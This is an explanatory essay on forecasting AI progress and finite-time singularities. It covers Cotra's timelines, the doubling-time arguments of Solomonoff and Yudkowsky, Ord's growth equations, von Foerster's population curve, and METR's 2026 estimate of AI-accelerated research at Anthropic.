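Forecasters have known for years that hardware trends alone are not enough to predict AI progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would affect the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates were based on several comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human lifetime or in the whole of evolution, and spanned many orders of magnitude. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, using separate terms for hardware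 prices, the budget of the largest training run and algorithmic progress.

Measurements from after 2020 make it possible to check each term:

| Term | Cotra's assumption | Doublings per year, assumed | Doublings per year, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | 0.4 | 0.4 (Pilz and colleagues) |
| Spending | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 years | 0.5 | 0.9 (Pilz and colleagues) |
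| Algorithms | requirement halves every 2 to 3 years | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 2.6 (threefold to sixfold a year) |

Cotra's hardware assumption was almost exactly right. The spending comparison is only rough, because Pilz and colleagues measured the cost of whole machines between 2019 and 2025, while Cotra's two-year doubling applies to single training runs after 2025. The largest error was in algorithms, which improved at least three times as fast as Cotra assumed.

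That error can move a forecast by many years. In the 2022 simulations of training runs that gradually slow down, the largest run passes the median of Cotra's requirements, about 2 × 10^34 operations, in August 2046. Those simulations leave algorithms out. Adding efficiency growth from 2020 to the median path gives these dates:

| Efficiency growth | Date of passing the median requirement |
|---|---|
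| None | 2046 |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | about 2039 |
| 3 times a year | about 2031 |
| 6 times a year | about 2028 |

The last two dates need more algorithmic progress than the cap in Cotra's report, which ranged from 10-fold to 100,000-fold depending on the comparison. They also rely on a biological comparison, which may not give the right requirement. But the date moves by 18 years across the four rows, even though the hardware path is the same in all of them.

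In 2020, Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved it to about 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. One reason was that Cotra now thought an AI that could automate AI research would be enough, since it could bring about the rest. Cotra also gave more weight to the possibility that training on short tasks would suffice, which would reduce the computation required. The revision therefore came largely from new views about what the computation had to achieve, which hardware records could not have provided.

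### Forecasts that expected too little

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas they overestimated TOP500 performance. Even superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

Scores on difficult tests are especially hard to predict. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The next month OpenAI reported about 25 percent for o3. On an S-shaped curve like the one Ho and colleagues use, scores change fastest in the middle of the range, so moderately underestimating a model's capability can lead to a predicted score that is much too low.

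## Solomonoff's argument that doubling times will shrink

A quantity with a fixed doubling time stays finite at every date. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a process that would instead lead to a vertical asymptote, or finite-time singularity. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that machines would one day do computer science research as well as people. When artificial researchers had doubled the size of the research community, the cost would halve in two years. As computing became cheaper, the same budget would fund more artificial researchers, who would shorten the next halving again.

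### Two years, one year, six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a simpler version in 1996, which Hutter (2012) quotes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* Computer speed doubles every two years because researchers need that long to double it. Suppose that equally capable AI programs take over the research, running on the computers they improve. After two years they have doubled their own speed, so they finish the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

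2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed. This total approaches four as n grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Each doubling still takes two years of the researchers' own working time, but that work takes less calendar time as they speed up.

The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why a doubling should always take two years of working time. Yudkowsky (1998) later said the scenario illustrated positive feedback but was not a plausible course of events, partly because nothing justified continuing the doubling time forever. He still expected a singularity, and thought the scenario was too pessimistic because it left out AI that became smarter as well as faster.

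Solomonoff had used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured by how many human-sized research communities it would buy at the starting price. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, so the cost of computing halves every four years if c stays at 1, and every 4/c years if c stays at another value.

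Any positive R leads to infinity. Solomonoff calculated that reaching it takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Solving the equations exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only 17 years. He expected ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain to cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1 and lead to infinity in about 2036.

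Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point, but he thought the research community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years. Even that growth would require the cost of computing to halve every 4/100 of a year, or about 15 days, when c reaches 100, yet a modern processor takes about three months to manufacture.

### Which doubling times have a finite sum

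A quantity that keeps doubling reaches infinity at a finite date only if its doubling times have a finite sum. They must shrink toward zero, and do so quickly enough. Three series that all begin with a two-year doubling show the difference:

- **2, 2, 2, …** The sum after n doublings is 2n years, which grows without limit. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- **2/n, or 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, …** The sum is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …). The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, so do the next four terms, and so do the eight after those. The sum therefore also grows without limit, though very slowly.
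- **2 × 0.9^n, starting at n = 0, or 2, 1.8, 1.62, …** Each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before. The sum is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 years.

| Years elapsed | Doublings, constant | Doublings, 2/n | Doublings, 2 × 0.9^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 82 | 6 |
| 19 | 9 | about 7,500 | 28 |
| 20 | 10 | 12,366 | infinitely many |

After ten years, the series that is heading for infinity is only one doubling ahead of the exponential. The 2/n series, which never reaches infinity, is far ahead of both, and it stays ahead of the series heading for infinity until the last instant of year 20. Fast growth over a limited period therefore does not reliably show whether a singularity is coming.

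The date is also very sensitive to how quickly the doubling times shrink. If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took, the projection reaches infinity after 2/(1 − q) years. That is 4 years for Yudkowsky's q of 0.5, 20 years for 0.9, 40 years for 0.95 and 200 years for 0.99, and it never happens if q is 1, because the doubling time then stays fixed.

### Growth equations with an exponent

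Many recent models of AI that improves itself use a single equation, which Ord (2026) examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A measures the capability or efficiency of AI, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, the doubling times therefore have a finite sum. Suppose the growth rate at the start corresponds to a doubling time of T years. Infinity then arrives after T/((r − 1) × ln 2) years, which gives these results for T = 2:

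| Exponent r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | never |
| 1 | 1 | never |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | 289 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 29 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.9 years |

Yudkowsky's argument corresponds to r = 2. Infinity comes after 2.9 years instead of four because, in this equation, AI benefits from each small improvement immediately rather than only after a full doubling.

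The value of r depends on two opposing effects. More researchers make faster progress, but doubling their number multiplies the pace by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, because some duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, at a rate described by β. If AI does all the research and its effective workforce grows in proportion to A, then r = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches infinity if λ is larger than β.

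In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad regards the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as a serious obstacle, citing Bloom and colleagues' finding that chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. But chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, while an 18-fold increase in effort is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, which would make λ about five times as large as β. In this model, chip research would have become harder much too slowly to stop Solomonoff's feedback. However, the model leaves out factories and assumes that denser chips bring a proportional increase in the number of AI researchers.

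The equation's form also matters. If dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the total time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Ord calls the requirement that this integral be finite the blow-up condition. A^r meets it whenever r is greater than 1, but A × log A does not, even though it grows faster than A. A × log A produces doubly exponential growth, A₀ raised to the power e^t, which overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Research might grow this way if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord notes that Kurzweil also preferred this form, finding it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

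### Why each generation must take less time

All these equations assume that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, a better chip or model can help design its successor only once it has been built. Ord calls the time needed to complete one such feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time stays constant, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so no singularity is possible, however large the gains.

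Suppose that every generation takes a year and squares the speed of the one before, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The four generations contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the average doubling time falls from a year to about six weeks. But the doublings in each generation still add up to a year, so the sum of all doubling times is infinite.

Ord proves that a singularity needs both a finite sum of generation times and gains that add up to infinity. If generation times shrink fast enough, as when they halve in Yudkowsky's argument, adding the same amount to A each generation is enough. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives an example of gains that are too small. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, intelligence never exceeds twice its starting level, even after infinitely many generations.

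Chips are unlikely to bring generation times near zero, because engineers have to design, manufacture and install them before the next generation can benefit, which takes months or years. A new manufacturing method takes even longer. Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on current chips, to take decades to develop. Software loops can be much faster. Better pretraining takes months, and an AI system could redesign its scaffold (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools) in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon.

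Thorstad makes a related point about bottlenecks. If AI could speed up nine tenths of a process without limit, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. A two-year chip generation would still take at least about ten weeks.

Any such minimum changes the result of Yudkowsky's series completely. The next table halves the doubling time from two years until it reaches a minimum and then keeps it there:

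| Minimum doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 5 | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 9 | 512-fold |
| 6 months | 16 | 65,536-fold |
| 3 months | 29 | about 540 million-fold |
| None | infinitely many after 4 years | infinite |

Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but faster. Ord thinks AI could plausibly follow a similar course, in which growth accelerates while generation times fall, becomes exponential at a faster rate, and finally levels off. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without a singularity, would fit a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous.

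### From an 18-month doubling to 2032

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) starts with processors that double in performance every 18 months and reaches a singularity in about 12 years, around 2032.

In the first stage, people design the machines and growth is exponential. Kendiukhov takes 10^19 FLOPS for a human brain, the median of published estimates, and 10^17 for a computer such as Summit. Closing this hundredfold gap takes 6.64 doublings, or ten years. AI then replaces the engineers, and the growth equation changes to

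dA/dt = k × A²

With the growth rate carried over from the first stage, this equation reaches infinity after another 2.16 years.

The finite date comes from the assumption that A is squared in the second stage. No data support that choice, because the 18-month trend describes only the years before AI takes over. If the exponent were 1.1 instead of 2, with the same growth rate at the handover, the second stage would last about 22 years, and with an exponent of 1 it would never end. Kendiukhov also shows that a logarithmic relationship gives no singularity, and accepts that we cannot tell from the current trend which relationship would hold.

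Errors in the brain estimate matter less. Each factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by five years, so the highest estimate Kendiukhov cites, 10^25 FLOPS, would delay the singularity by 30 years. The doubling time affects both stages, and the total wait is 8.1 times as long. A doubling time of 18 months gives a wait of 12 years, but 31 months, the time the top TOP500 score took to double after November 2020, gives 21 years.

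### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

World population once followed a curve of this kind closely. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted historical estimates with a hyperbola:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. The curve corresponds to r of about 2 in Ord's equation, so the population's growth rate is roughly proportional to its size. One explanation is that more people produce more inventions, which allow the world to support more people.

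| Year | Von Foerster's curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The population growth rate peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then declined, whereas on von Foerster's hyperbolic curve it would have kept rising. Kendiukhov dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to about 1970. Yet total population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. Someone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have concluded that von Foerster's forecast was slightly too low, even though growth had begun to slow some 20 years earlier.

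A larger population no longer meant a higher growth rate, because families had fewer children as incomes, schooling and access to contraception improved. The curve could not have lasted in any case, since by mid-2025 it required the population to double in less time than a pregnancy. When the date arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

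### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Kendiukhov suggested that AI might start to speed up progress before it fully replaced human engineers, so observers could look for signs of feedback before then. The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees.

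METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025.

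The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complicated work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

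Doubling the pace also requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because experiments need computing power as well as people. In July, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Tadepalli's model, in which progress rises with the 0.55 power of research labour, implies the same figure, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.

Taken at face value, METR's estimate means that the time needed for a given amount of progress has halved once. If the next year's worth of progress took half as long as the last, and each later step halved the time again, progress would become infinite in a year. If each step were only 1.3 times as fast as the one before, this would take more than three years, and at 1.1 times it would take ten. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. All of these dates assume that a speed-up measured once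 will repeat forever, but a one-time jump to a faster exponential would fit the same measurement.

Epoch AI tested several curves, including a hyperbola, on records of AI progress since 2023. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted unseen data best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The acceleration since 2023 could therefore come largely from a new kind of model. METR's estimate covers a shorter, later period and adds evidence that AI assistance now contributes to the acceleration too, but neither analysis establishes a hyperbolic trend.

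### Forecasts of automated research

METR's figures led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to expect automated AI research much sooner. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had barely changed their dates (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

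The group calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even the group's most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Some of its new methods extend the recent pace in a straight line and still give a date in 2027, so the forecast does not depend on a finite-time singularity. The forecast relies heavily on METR's uncertain estimate, which the group calls its biggest single source of evidence.

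Events have weakened some of the objections to Solomonoff's argument. Walsh argued in 2016 that being good at a task does not bring the ability to improve the underlying learning method, and pointed out that people, not neural networks, had made every advance in deep learning. If METR is right, AI now contributes substantially to that work. Thorstad's bottlenecks remain a possible obstacle, although METR found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. The researcher Ege Erdil similarly argues that computing power and experiments limit AI research, so automating the researchers may not be enough to set off runaway growth.

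Faster progress in the next few years would not settle whether a singularity lay ahead. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. The choice of measure can also mislead. As an AI system approaches perfect reliability, its average time between errors goes to infinity, but it may still be unable to do anything outside the tested tasks. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.
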